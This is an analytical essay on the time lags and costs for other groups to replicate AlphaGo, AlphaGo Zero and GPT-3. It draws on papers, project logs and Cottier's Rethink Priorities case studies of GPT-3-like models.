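Outside developers could not test their programs directly against AlphaGo. On the day the paper was published, one programmer asked on the mailing list whether DeepMind would let AlphaGo play on KGS, where it could have played other programs. DeepMind instead chose AlphaGo's opponents and released the records of some games. It retired AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke.

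The program also kept improving. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, later rated three versions on one scale:

- 3,144 for the one that beat Fan Hui in October 2015
- 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016
- 4,858 for the one that won 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017

The gap between the first two implies that the later version would win about 97% of their games. The AlphaGo that played Ke also needed only a tenth of the computing used against Lee, according to Okun's report of a talk by David Silver, who led the project. When DeepZenGo won its game against Cho, DeepMind was about to reveal a program about 1,700 points stronger than the one in the published paper.

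Results against professionals provide a rough way to compare followers with the two earlier versions:

| Target | Follower's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, published 27 January 2016 | DeepZenGo wins one of three games against Cho, 20 November 2016 | just under 10 months |
| The same version, by a stricter test | DeepZenGo beats Iyama in the World Go Championship, March 2017 | about 14 months |
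| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Fine Art beats Ke with a two-stone handicap, January 2018 | at most 22 months |

The 10-month figure is generous to DeepZenGo, which lost its match, whereas AlphaGo won all five official games against Fan. But Cho was a much stronger opponent than Fan, a 2-dan professional, and AlphaGo also lost two of five faster, unofficial games to Fan. In the thread on the Cho match, pookpooi guessed that DeepZenGo was about as good as the single-machine AlphaGo of the Fan period. If so, it was still about 250 rating points weaker than the version that played Fan. A lag of 10 to 14 months from publication to the first follower seems reasonable. Counting from the Fan match, which DeepMind kept secret for over three months, adds three to four months.

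The lag for the Lee version is much less certain. DeepZenGo's two losses in March 2017 suggest that it had not matched that version a year later. Fine Art's win over Ke was harder than beating Lee on even terms, though it was only one game, so Tencent had probably passed this target some time before. The win also came three months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and Tencent could have borrowed from that newer method. By May 2018 another Chinese program, Golaxy, had also beaten Ke, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo’s pioneering work* (2018).

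All of these programs emulated AlphaGo. CGI's makers came closest to replicating it, but they changed the value network, and nobody could check the result against the original.

### Were game records the barrier?

Tanksley and Wunsch, by contrast, write that attempts to replicate the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere", because it had learned from hundreds of thousands of master-level games and outsiders could not easily obtain so many. They call this a major roadblock until AlphaGo Zero removed the need for such games in October 2017.

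Other teams could get game records similar to those DeepMind used for its policy network. DeepMind trained that network on about 160,000 games from the KGS server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan there, which are mostly amateur ranks. Tian and Zhu used about 170,000 games from what they call the public KGS dataset, and they also bought GoGoD, a collection of about 80,000 games that contains professional games. Networks trained on either collection reached comparable strength, and CGI was trained on both. The games DeepMind used for its fast predictor came from a second server and may have been harder to get, but Darkforest managed with hand-written rules instead.

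The timing also counts against the claim, since DeepZenGo, Fine Art and CGI had produced strong results before the AlphaGo Zero paper. The method depended on human games, but several teams had them. It also needed far more self-play games, which the Taiwanese team could generate on four gaming graphics cards.

Tanksley and Wunsch's argument is stronger for public, volunteer-run copies, which did multiply after AlphaGo Zero. But the new method was also simpler, using one network instead of two and no quick games played to the end. That simplicity could explain the volunteers' interest at least as well as a shortage of game records.

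## AlphaGo Zero: open copies and the fall in computing cost

On 18 October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Copying it required no human game records, but it took far more computing than those who copied the first AlphaGo had used.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games of a match against that version. It ran on four TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, over 300 points above the version of AlphaGo that had won 60 online games. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games from the KGS server. That network was stronger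 at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day.

### How the program trains itself

AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of separate policy and value networks. For any position, this network gives a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. Training works as follows:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are close to random.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of a tree search like AlphaGo's, but the network alone judges each new position, without a quick game to the end. The program then plays the move the search tried most often or, early in the game, picks one at random in proportion to the tries.
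3. For each position, the program stores the share of tries each move received, π, and the eventual winner, *z* (1 or −1).
4. Other chips train the network on random samples from recent games, adjusting its parameters to reduce

   (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it if it wins at least 55%. The program then returns to step 2.

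The first term of the formula penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. The third keeps the parameters (θ) small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its games.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and uses 40% of its tries on that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 40%. The next search then starts from a better guess, so it can find still better moves.

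DeepMind simplified the method that December. The new program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero skips step 5 and always plays with the latest network, so no machine has to wait for a test match to finish. Facebook researchers later trained a small network with each method for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won 100–0 (Tian, Ma and colleagues, *ELF OpenGo*, 2019).

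### Why playing the games costs so much

The first AlphaGo had also played about 30 million games against itself, but it ran its network only once per move. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games, 29 million, in its 40-day run, but it ran its network up to 1,600 times per move.

Even the three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which at about 200 moves per game required roughly 1.6 trillion evaluations. The training in step 4 used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion in all. Learning from a position takes perhaps three times as much computation as evaluating it, so self-play still accounted for more than 99% of the total. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play games and only 64 to train the network.

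The AlphaGo Zero paper did not give the number of machines that played the games, but outsiders could estimate it. At 0.4 seconds per move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so finishing 4.9 million games in three days means playing about 1,500 at once.

Two days after the announcement, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written an earlier Go program called Leela, estimated how long an ordinary person would need to generate the self-play games. In *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017), a thread on the computer Go mailing list, he describes rebuilding the larger network in Caffe, Berkeley's free software library, and timing it on a gaming GPU. One self-play move took 9.3 seconds, so the 29 million games would take about 1,700 years. He asked readers to tell him he had missed a factor of 100.

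He had not, but he and others on the list saw how to start smaller. A network with half as many layers, each half as wide, needs about an eighth of the computation, and running 400 simulations per move instead of 1,600 cuts that by another factor of four. Together, these changes reduce 1,700 years on one card to about 53, or eight months for 80 people with a card each. The group could also use the saved games to train a bigger network later.

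### Four open copies

Four projects published working copies of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero within about a year and a half:

| Program | Who trained it | Hardware for self-play | Best evidence of strength | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Volunteers, from late 2017 | Their own computers | Strongest public program in April 2018 | Code, networks and games |
| PhoenixGo | Engineers at Tencent's WeChat | Thousands of idle servers | Won a world computer championship in April 2018 | Program and trained network, May 2018 |
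| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | Up to 2,000 GPUs | Beat four top professionals 20–0 | Code and network, May 2018; games, February 2019 |
| Minigo | A team using Google's cloud | 600 to 800 TPUs | Level with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by 2019 | Code, data and a log of its mistakes |

Pascutto's plan became Leela Zero. Volunteers with graphics cards downloaded a small program that fetched the current network, played games in the background and uploaded the results to a central server. Leela Zero's project page calls the software an open-source AlphaGo Zero "for all intents and purposes", except that it lacked DeepMind's trained parameters, which the volunteers had to recompute.

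By April 2018 Leela Zero's volunteers had the strongest program anyone could download, but it was well short of the best, losing to Facebook's program 980–18. According to Jane Street, a trading firm whose blog covered a later Go project, Leela Zero took more than a year to reach top level. From 2018 the volunteers also trained it on games generated with Facebook's stronger networks, so their later progress was partly due to Facebook's hardware.

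A few WeChat engineers who normally worked on machine translation built PhoenixGo. They used spare capacity on the company's servers (TechNode, 2018), which consisted of thousands of ordinary CPU machines, according to BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. PhoenixGo began playing online in January 2018, won more than 200 games in a row and won the championship at the end of April, six months after DeepMind's paper. Tencent had bought the servers to run a messaging service, and Leela Zero's volunteers had mostly bought their graphics cards for other purposes, so both projects used hardware that already existed.

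Facebook's researchers began in January 2018, according to a timeline in Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, and released their program on 2 May, six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported a 14–0 record against four of the world's top 30 players, which later grew to 20–0. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds a move. Facebook had a head start because it already had Darkforest, and the new program reused Darkforest's Go engine. A company starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

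Facebook changed the code while training the network that won those 20 games, so even its own researchers could not reproduce it. They later trained a new network from scratch on 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, which is the source of the usual figure of 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. The new network reached superhuman strength after nine days. It matched the earlier network about two-thirds of the way through its training, and by the end was winning 60% of games against it.

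Tian and colleagues describe this second network as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Nobody outside DeepMind could test that directly, and the 40-day version was much stronger. The lag of six and a half months is therefore the time taken to match the smaller, three-day version, as judged by results against human players.

### What the papers left out

Tanksley and Wunsch write that DeepMind's papers gave enough detail to build a similar system "with some assumptions". The teams that tried to build one found that these assumptions could delay them by months.

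Tian and colleagues list several settings missing from both papers. One constant controls how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried. They tried several values and settled on 1.5. Another setting, virtual loss, is used when several simulations search the same tree at once. The program temporarily counts a loss against any move that one simulation is examining, to steer the others toward different moves. They chose a virtual loss of 1. With 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the standard version, and with 2 it won 32%.

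Other problems came from standard software. The network contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using running averages. In the usual implementation, these averages lagged behind the changing network and weakened its play. Facebook fixed this by recalculating the averages after every 1,000 batches. Minigo's team made a different mistake with the same layers, and estimated that it slowed their first run about tenfold.

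Minigo's log, *Results*, is the best record of the problems that can delay a capable team. Its first full-size run, which began in December 2017, had a learning-rate schedule wrong by a factor of ten. The next run had a bug that effectively trained the network on noise, and another in spring 2018 stalled for reasons the team never fully established. In July the team got about 600 TPUs and played 14 million games in two weeks. The resulting program beat every professional who played it but lost to Leela Zero. A further run of 22 million games, more than four times as many as in DeepMind's three-day run, produced a program that was still weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

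The missing piece was a starting value in the search. The search prefers moves with good average results, so it needs a provisional result for moves it has not yet tried. DeepMind's paper set this value to zero. Minigo's team understood results to range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), so an untried move would count as an even game. The search would then check every legal move when the player was behind, since each looked better than those already examined, but hardly any when the player was ahead. This seemed wrong to the team, so they used the average result of the current position instead. People had already argued about the starting value on the mailing list, and a reply from one of the paper's main authors did not settle it.

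In September 2018 the team set the value of untried moves to zero anyway, but stopped after three days because training was unstable. Later, on a forum for Leela Zero's chess offshoot, they learned that AlphaGo Zero had counted untried moves as losses. Zero means a loss on a scale from 0 to 1, which may explain the confusion. They began counting untried moves as losses in the middle of a run, and the program quickly became much stronger. It went on to beat the last Leela Zero network from before the volunteers began using Facebook's games. *Minigo* (2019) reports that the finished system could match Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after ten days on 800 TPUs.

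Minigo had ample hardware by July 2018 but needed at least two more months to catch up, mainly because its team had misunderstood one number. The missing knowledge was only partly tacit in the strict sense, since DeepMind could have printed the number. Recognising from a few graphs that a training run has gone wrong is closer to a craft skill, and Minigo's team had to build much of its monitoring software before it could do that. Once somebody had worked out an answer, it spread to everyone through public forums and open code.

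### KataGo: the same strength for a fiftieth of the computing

Releasing the code did not make the training affordable. Facebook AI Research (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not reproduce its results even with the code, and released 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks to help them.

David Wu of Jane Street had the same problem. He had started experimenting with Go networks as a personal project, and soon needed full training runs to test all his ideas. His program, KataGo, learns from self-play like AlphaZero but uses each game much more efficiently. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) measured how much each of his changes helped by removing one at a time in two-day runs and comparing how long training took to reach the same rating.

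| Change | How it works | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | The network learns who ends up with each point of the board and by how much, as well as who wins | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | Each part of the network can use information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | The network receives facts such as which stones a simple forced sequence would capture | 1.55× |
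| Varying search depth | The program searches a quarter of its moves deeply and the rest quickly | 1.37× |
| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration | The search must give unlikely moves a fair try, and the program removes the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25× |

CGI had already used ownership predictions, and Darkforest had predicted the opponent's reply.

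Varying the search depth deals with a conflict in AlphaZero's method between playing many games and searching deeply on each move. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so learning to judge positions requires many games, even if the play is slightly worse. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches. For most of its training, KataGo used 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 200 on the rest, an average of 400, and learned only from the deep searches. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 simulations on every move.

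The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short test runs understated them, because several changes helped more as training went on. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages. By his rough formula, an evaluation by the first network took about one twenty-fourth as much computation as one by the final network. Differences in software probably account for some of the rest.

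The comparison in GPU-days is simple:

- ELF OpenGo: 2,000 GPUs × 14 days = 28,000 GPU-days
- KataGo: about 27 GPUs × 19 days = 513 GPU-days

The ratio is about 55, which Wu rounds to 50 because Facebook chose its final network from a point 13 to 14 days into the run. Both projects used Nvidia V100 GPUs. Wu again got a factor of about 50 when he instead counted network evaluations, weighting each by network size.

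KataGo was also slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo. In three matches of 400 games, each on a single GPU, it won 239, 246 and 254 games. Both programs had the same number of simulations per move in the first match and about the same time in the other two.

The GPU-day figures leave out both teams' earlier experiments and do not adjust for other differences between the projects. Wu could learn from Facebook's published code and settings, and Facebook was not trying to minimise computation. Its researchers later judged that half as much training might have given similar strength, which would reduce the ratio to about 27.

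### Who could afford to copy it

People therefore responded to the same published method in very different ways. Facebook had thousands of GPUs and needed about half a year. Pascutto had one graphics card, and the estimated computing time was 1,700 years, so he recruited other people with graphics cards. Wu lacked the computing power for a conventional run and found a method that needed much less.

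The short lag in 2018 is good evidence that at least two large companies had the necessary hardware, but poor evidence that many groups did. Leela Zero qualifies this only a little, because although there were enough graphics cards in private homes, no single volunteer had enough and pooling them was slow.

With KataGo's method, many more people could train a Go program. Several had already used Wu's code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in a few days on a single GPU.

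A recent chess project gives an idea of how much computing self-play training now takes. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from random parameters in 20 GPU-days (2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs). The program played 3.25 million games and used several ideas also found in KataGo, including global pooling and extra predictions. With 100,000 simulations per move, which take under five seconds, it reached a rating of about 3,250 against versions of Stockfish with a fixed limit on their search.

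AlphaZero trained for chess in nine hours, according to Tanksley and Wunsch. On 5,000 TPUs, that is about 1,900 chip-days. Braun's run used roughly a hundredth as many, though on different chips. Nobody has tested the two programs against each other. Braun's run also cannot be compared directly with KataGo's 513 GPU-days, because chess has a smaller board and far fewer legal moves per turn than Go.

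## GPT-3: the companies that built comparable models

Training GPT-3 took about five times as many GPU-days as Facebook's 2,000-GPU Go run, on the same type of chip. OpenAI never released the trained model, so until other groups gave away similar models in 2022, a company that wanted its own had to train one.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI published most of the details of how it built GPT-3. The model is a transformer, a neural network whose layers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. Brown and colleagues took the architecture of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, made it over 100 times larger, and limited attention in some layers to nearby tokens. Their paper gives the number of layers (96), the width of each layer (12,288 units), and the length of text the model can read at once (2,048 tokens). It also gives the learning rate, which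 controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the amount of text per step. The paper includes the same details for seven smaller versions.

Followers could copy these settings instead of searching for good ones. Rethink Priorities estimates that this saves about 8% of the total compute cost of a replication, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%.

The paper also lists the training text:

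| Source | Share of training | Average passes through the source | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (selected web pages) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 (a collection of online books) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 (a smaller collection of online books) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

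Anyone could download the raw web pages from Common Crawl. OpenAI cut its copy from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled high-quality text and removing near-duplicates. It also sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the remaining web pages.

OpenAI kept the finished dataset, the training code and the parameters private. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an online interface, where they sent text and received the model's continuation.

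The missing code was a serious obstacle because GPT-3 doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and the V100 GPUs that OpenAI used hold at most 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 11 of them. Training needs much more memory, because the program also stores running averages that it uses to adjust each parameter. Rae and colleagues put the total for DeepMind's Gopher at 2.5 terabytes, which would fill at least 160 of the processor cores they used.

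Developers therefore have to divide the work in several ways at once. They can split the multiplications within a layer between chips, put different layers on different chips, and run several copies of the model on different text. The chips must also exchange results without spending most of their time waiting. Brown and colleagues mention that they split the model both within and across layers, but they provide no software for doing it. Nvidia supplied much of the missing software with Megatron-LM, a free program for training large transformers, and in April 2021 its researchers explained how to combine these methods across thousands of GPUs.

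### The models that followed

The compute needed to train such a model is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Training GPT-3 therefore took 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

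The table applies this formula to GPT-3 and six later models. The token counts come from the developers. Cottier estimated most of the training dates and all of the comparisons with GPT-3, and he is generally about 80% confident in the comparisons.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
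| GPT-3 | OpenAI | About October 2019 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | – |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | About October 2020 | April 2021 | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.5 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | By May 2021 | May 2021 | 204 billion | 560 billion | 6.9 (disputed) | Possibly as good |
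| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 | Much better |

The evidence is best for Gopher. Rae and colleagues found that it beat the best published result from any earlier language model, not just GPT-3, on 100 of 124 tasks. Its gains were largest in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller in logic and mathematics.

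HyperCLOVA is the least certain case. One public database lists its compute as 0.54 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the formula's estimate, but cites no source. Cottier was only 50% confident that the model was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

Some models are even harder to compare with GPT-3 because of language. GPT-3 learned mainly from English, while HyperCLOVA is a Korean model and PanGu-α a Chinese one. The research organisation GovAI found that developers of many Chinese models had tested them only on Chinese benchmarks, and that Huawei compared PanGu-α with an earlier Chinese model. In late 2021, the technology company Inspur and Baidu produced two more Chinese models, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan respectively. Cottier thought both were probably about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but he inferred this from their compute, not from a shared test.

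### PanGu-α had the parameters but not the training

Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* lists several of these models by size and cautions that a larger model is not necessarily better. PanGu-α, for example, had 18% more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on less than a seventh as many tokens, so it used about a sixth of the compute.

A formula that DeepMind researchers published in March 2022 gives an idea of how much this matters. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

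loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. For PanGu-α it gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.44 = 2.19. PanGu-α's extra parameters barely change the loss, but its shortage of training text raises it by 0.19. A model with about 3 billion parameters would reach the same loss of 2.19 if it trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did.

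The calculation is rough because the researchers did not fit the equation to Chinese text. But it supports Cottier, who was 90% confident that PanGu-α was clearly less capable than GPT-3. He could not tell whether its developers lacked time or money, or had run into a technical problem they could not fix.

GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. By the same formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. Outsiders learned this in March 2022, too late to help with any of the models in the table.

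### How Cottier studied the followers

Most of what we know about these companies' delays comes from Cottier's research for Rethink Priorities. He wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, mainly from public documents, and spent about 500 hours on the project. He also interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it met four conditions:

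- It learned by predicting the next token.
- It was "dense", meaning that it used all its parameters for every token.
- Its training took at least 10²³ FLOP.
- It had roughly enough training text for its size, by the scaling laws known at the time.

Cottier used compute as a stand-in for ability because developers tested their models on different benchmarks and in different languages. The threshold is about a third of GPT-3's compute, though in the notes to his database he describes it more strictly, as compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater. He also warns there that the database is incomplete.

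Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's research mentions nine models that preceded Meta's OPT-175B and dates the earliest to May 2021, when Naver announced HyperCLOVA. HyperCLOVA was the first of the nine to be announced publicly, but DeepMind had finished training another of them, Gopher, in December 2020. Cottier's wider survey, which ran to September 2022, found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. The 12 followers were the nine, OPT-175B, and two models from later in 2022, BLOOM and GLM-130B. If the low figure for HyperCLOVA's compute is right, HyperCLOVA misses the threshold and the number of followers falls to 11.

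Cottier acknowledged that his results were uncertain. Many of his estimates have ranges that span a factor of ten, he often generalised from a few cases, and many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard data. When a reader asked how much depended on the choice of GPT-3, Cottier guessed that the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average if his cases did not generalise. His account of what happened between 2020 and 2022 is more reliable than those broader claims.

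### Compute was the main barrier

Cottier concluded that a lack of access to compute held developers back the most, followed by a lack of expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimated that the final training run for GPT-3 cost OpenAI $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Failed runs and earlier experiments brought his estimate of the total to about $49 million.

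Other costs were much smaller than the cost of compute. For an average project of this kind, Rethink Priorities estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries. Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000, and compute about 31 times that. These ratios are rough (the 90% range for the first is 3 to 81), but compute is the larger cost even at the low end of both ranges.

Comparisons with other models support this. Developers with fewer resources soon matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, which Cottier attributes partly to cost. Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and its developers had newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, so training it may have been about 36 times cheaper than training GPT-3. Two graduate students at Brown University also replicated GPT-2, which needed about a hundredth of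 GPT-3's compute, on computers that Google lent them.

Expertise matters more than salaries suggest, however, because a company can have the money and still not find qualified people. Almost every successful project had a core team of at least ten, and about 40% of the members typically worked on infrastructure, such as dividing the model between chips. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities struggled to hire engineers for this work, and that it did not suit PhD students, who get little credit for it.

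Expertise can also replace some of the compute, because experienced teams waste less of it. Cottier's model of a project's computing bill amounts to

cost = C × K × D / U

C is what the final run would cost at list prices if the chips always worked at full speed. It was about $820,000 for GPT-3's compute on the cloud GPUs available in 2022. K is the project's total computing divided by the final run's computing, D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' full speed that the developer achieves.

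A leading laboratory might run its chips at 50% of full speed, use twice the final run's computing in total, including experiments (K = 2), and pay 30% of the list price because it owns the hardware. It would spend about $1 million. A less experienced team might run its chips at 30% of full speed, use five times the final run's computing in total and pay 63% of the list price, spending about $8.6 million. After allowing for uncertainty, Cottier estimated $2 million for a leading laboratory and $10 million for four people with two years of combined experience.

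He chose the inputs to be plausible and did not measure them. The model also includes cheap hardware in a team's talent, although a company gets cheap hardware by owning data centres. Without the difference in hardware costs, the less experienced team would pay about four times as much as the leading laboratory, instead of nearly nine times.

The known followers fit Cottier's ranking, since all were AI companies with more than $10 million in capital or partnerships that included one. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, was probably the smallest company to train such a model alone. Jurassic-1-Jumbo was a huge investment for AI21, which had raised a reported $34.5 million. Naver, by contrast, had assets of about $13 billion. In China, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory worked with Huawei on PanGu-α and supplied computing power to Baidu. Cottier found no model built by a government laboratory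 alone, though he could not rule out secret ones.

### Google and DeepMind lacked conviction, not resources

A shortage of compute cannot explain Google's delay. Google finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. AI21 Labs had trained a model comparable to GPT-3 about five months before that, with a tiny fraction of Google's money.

Google had the hardware to train a comparable model before OpenAI published GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* places Meena, a Google chatbot from earlier in 2020, at a similar scale of compute. Meena used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of GPT-3's total. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build a GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but may not have seen it as a priority.

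Cottier therefore concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but had not yet recognised how useful it would be or how predictably models improve with size.

Doubts about making models bigger were reasonable at the time. Brown and colleagues discuss LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. One recent model was about twice the size of another but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher, and other researchers had concluded that making models many times bigger was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when its input included worked examples.

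DeepMind was less doubtful than Google, which probably explains why it was faster. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was therefore already working on this when its seven-month lag began. A company with the same resources that started only after reading the GPT-3 paper would probably have needed longer.

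The evidence for this explanation is thin because it relies heavily on a few people's recollections. Turc also said that GPT-3 impressed researchers as engineering but did not surprise them. Cottier acknowledges that DeepMind's researchers may have expected as much from scaling as OpenAI's did, and that OpenAI was simply more willing to bet on it. In either case, the delay came from deciding whether to spend the money, so it belongs to the "time to decide" part of a replication lag.

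Publicity contributed to that decision, and Cottier ranks it first among the factors that sped up followers. OpenAI had deliberately written an undramatic paper and published it without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak for about six weeks, then soared in mid-July 2020, when people with access began posting examples of what the model could do, such as writing working software. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

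### If OpenAI had not published

Cottier also estimates that another group would have needed six months, with the same range, to reach the same result without OpenAI's papers. Both figures come from the same judgment, so neither is evidence for the other.

He began by asking when researchers would have expected a model like GPT-3, and averaged three answers:

| Basis | How much later than GPT-3 | Weight |
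|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models that use ten times the average | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's impression that GPT-3 moved other laboratories forward by about a year | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier lowered it to six, partly because of Turc's comments and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018. The average depends heavily on the weights, because the first two answers differ by almost two years even though they use much the same data.

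No other company announced a model like GPT-3 until Naver did a year later, which gave Naver enough time to have started the project after reading OpenAI's paper. This is at least consistent with his view that nobody else was about to publish the same result.

### How long the laboratories held their results back

OpenAI and DeepMind both waited before publishing. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before its paper came out, though he has little confidence in this date. He allows three months for testing and writing, which leaves a delay of four months. DeepMind's Gopher paper came out 12 months after training ended, so the same allowance gives a delay of nine months.

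OpenAI and DeepMind apparently both delayed publication partly out of caution. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper because of concerns about advanced AI. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier suspects that it delayed the paper for the same reason. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly but does not estimate by how much.

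On these dates, DeepMind finished training Gopher about 14 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.

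## GPT-3: the open copies, from GPT-J to OPT and BLOOM

While companies were building private rivals to GPT-3, other groups set out to make one that people could download. Volunteers roughly matched OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version within 13 months of the GPT-3 paper, but Meta released the first comparable full-size model two years after the paper.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Who supplied the computing | Who could download it |
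|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google, for free | Anyone |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google, for free | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave, for free | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Meta | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | French research agencies | Anyone |
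| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | Its developers | Anyone, possibly after approval |

### EleutherAI built its own dataset first

OpenAI had kept GPT-3's training text private, so the volunteers of EleutherAI had to assemble their own collection, which they called the Pile. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, film subtitles, computer code and e-mails from the energy company Enron. GPT-3 had learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia, so the two collections differed considerably. Black and colleagues call the training data the biggest unknown when they compare their models with OpenAI's.

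EleutherAI's volunteers made the Pile without funding, and companies soon used it. AI21 Labs told EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, and Meta later used part of it for OPT. A lack of training data was therefore not what kept most groups from building a GPT-3.

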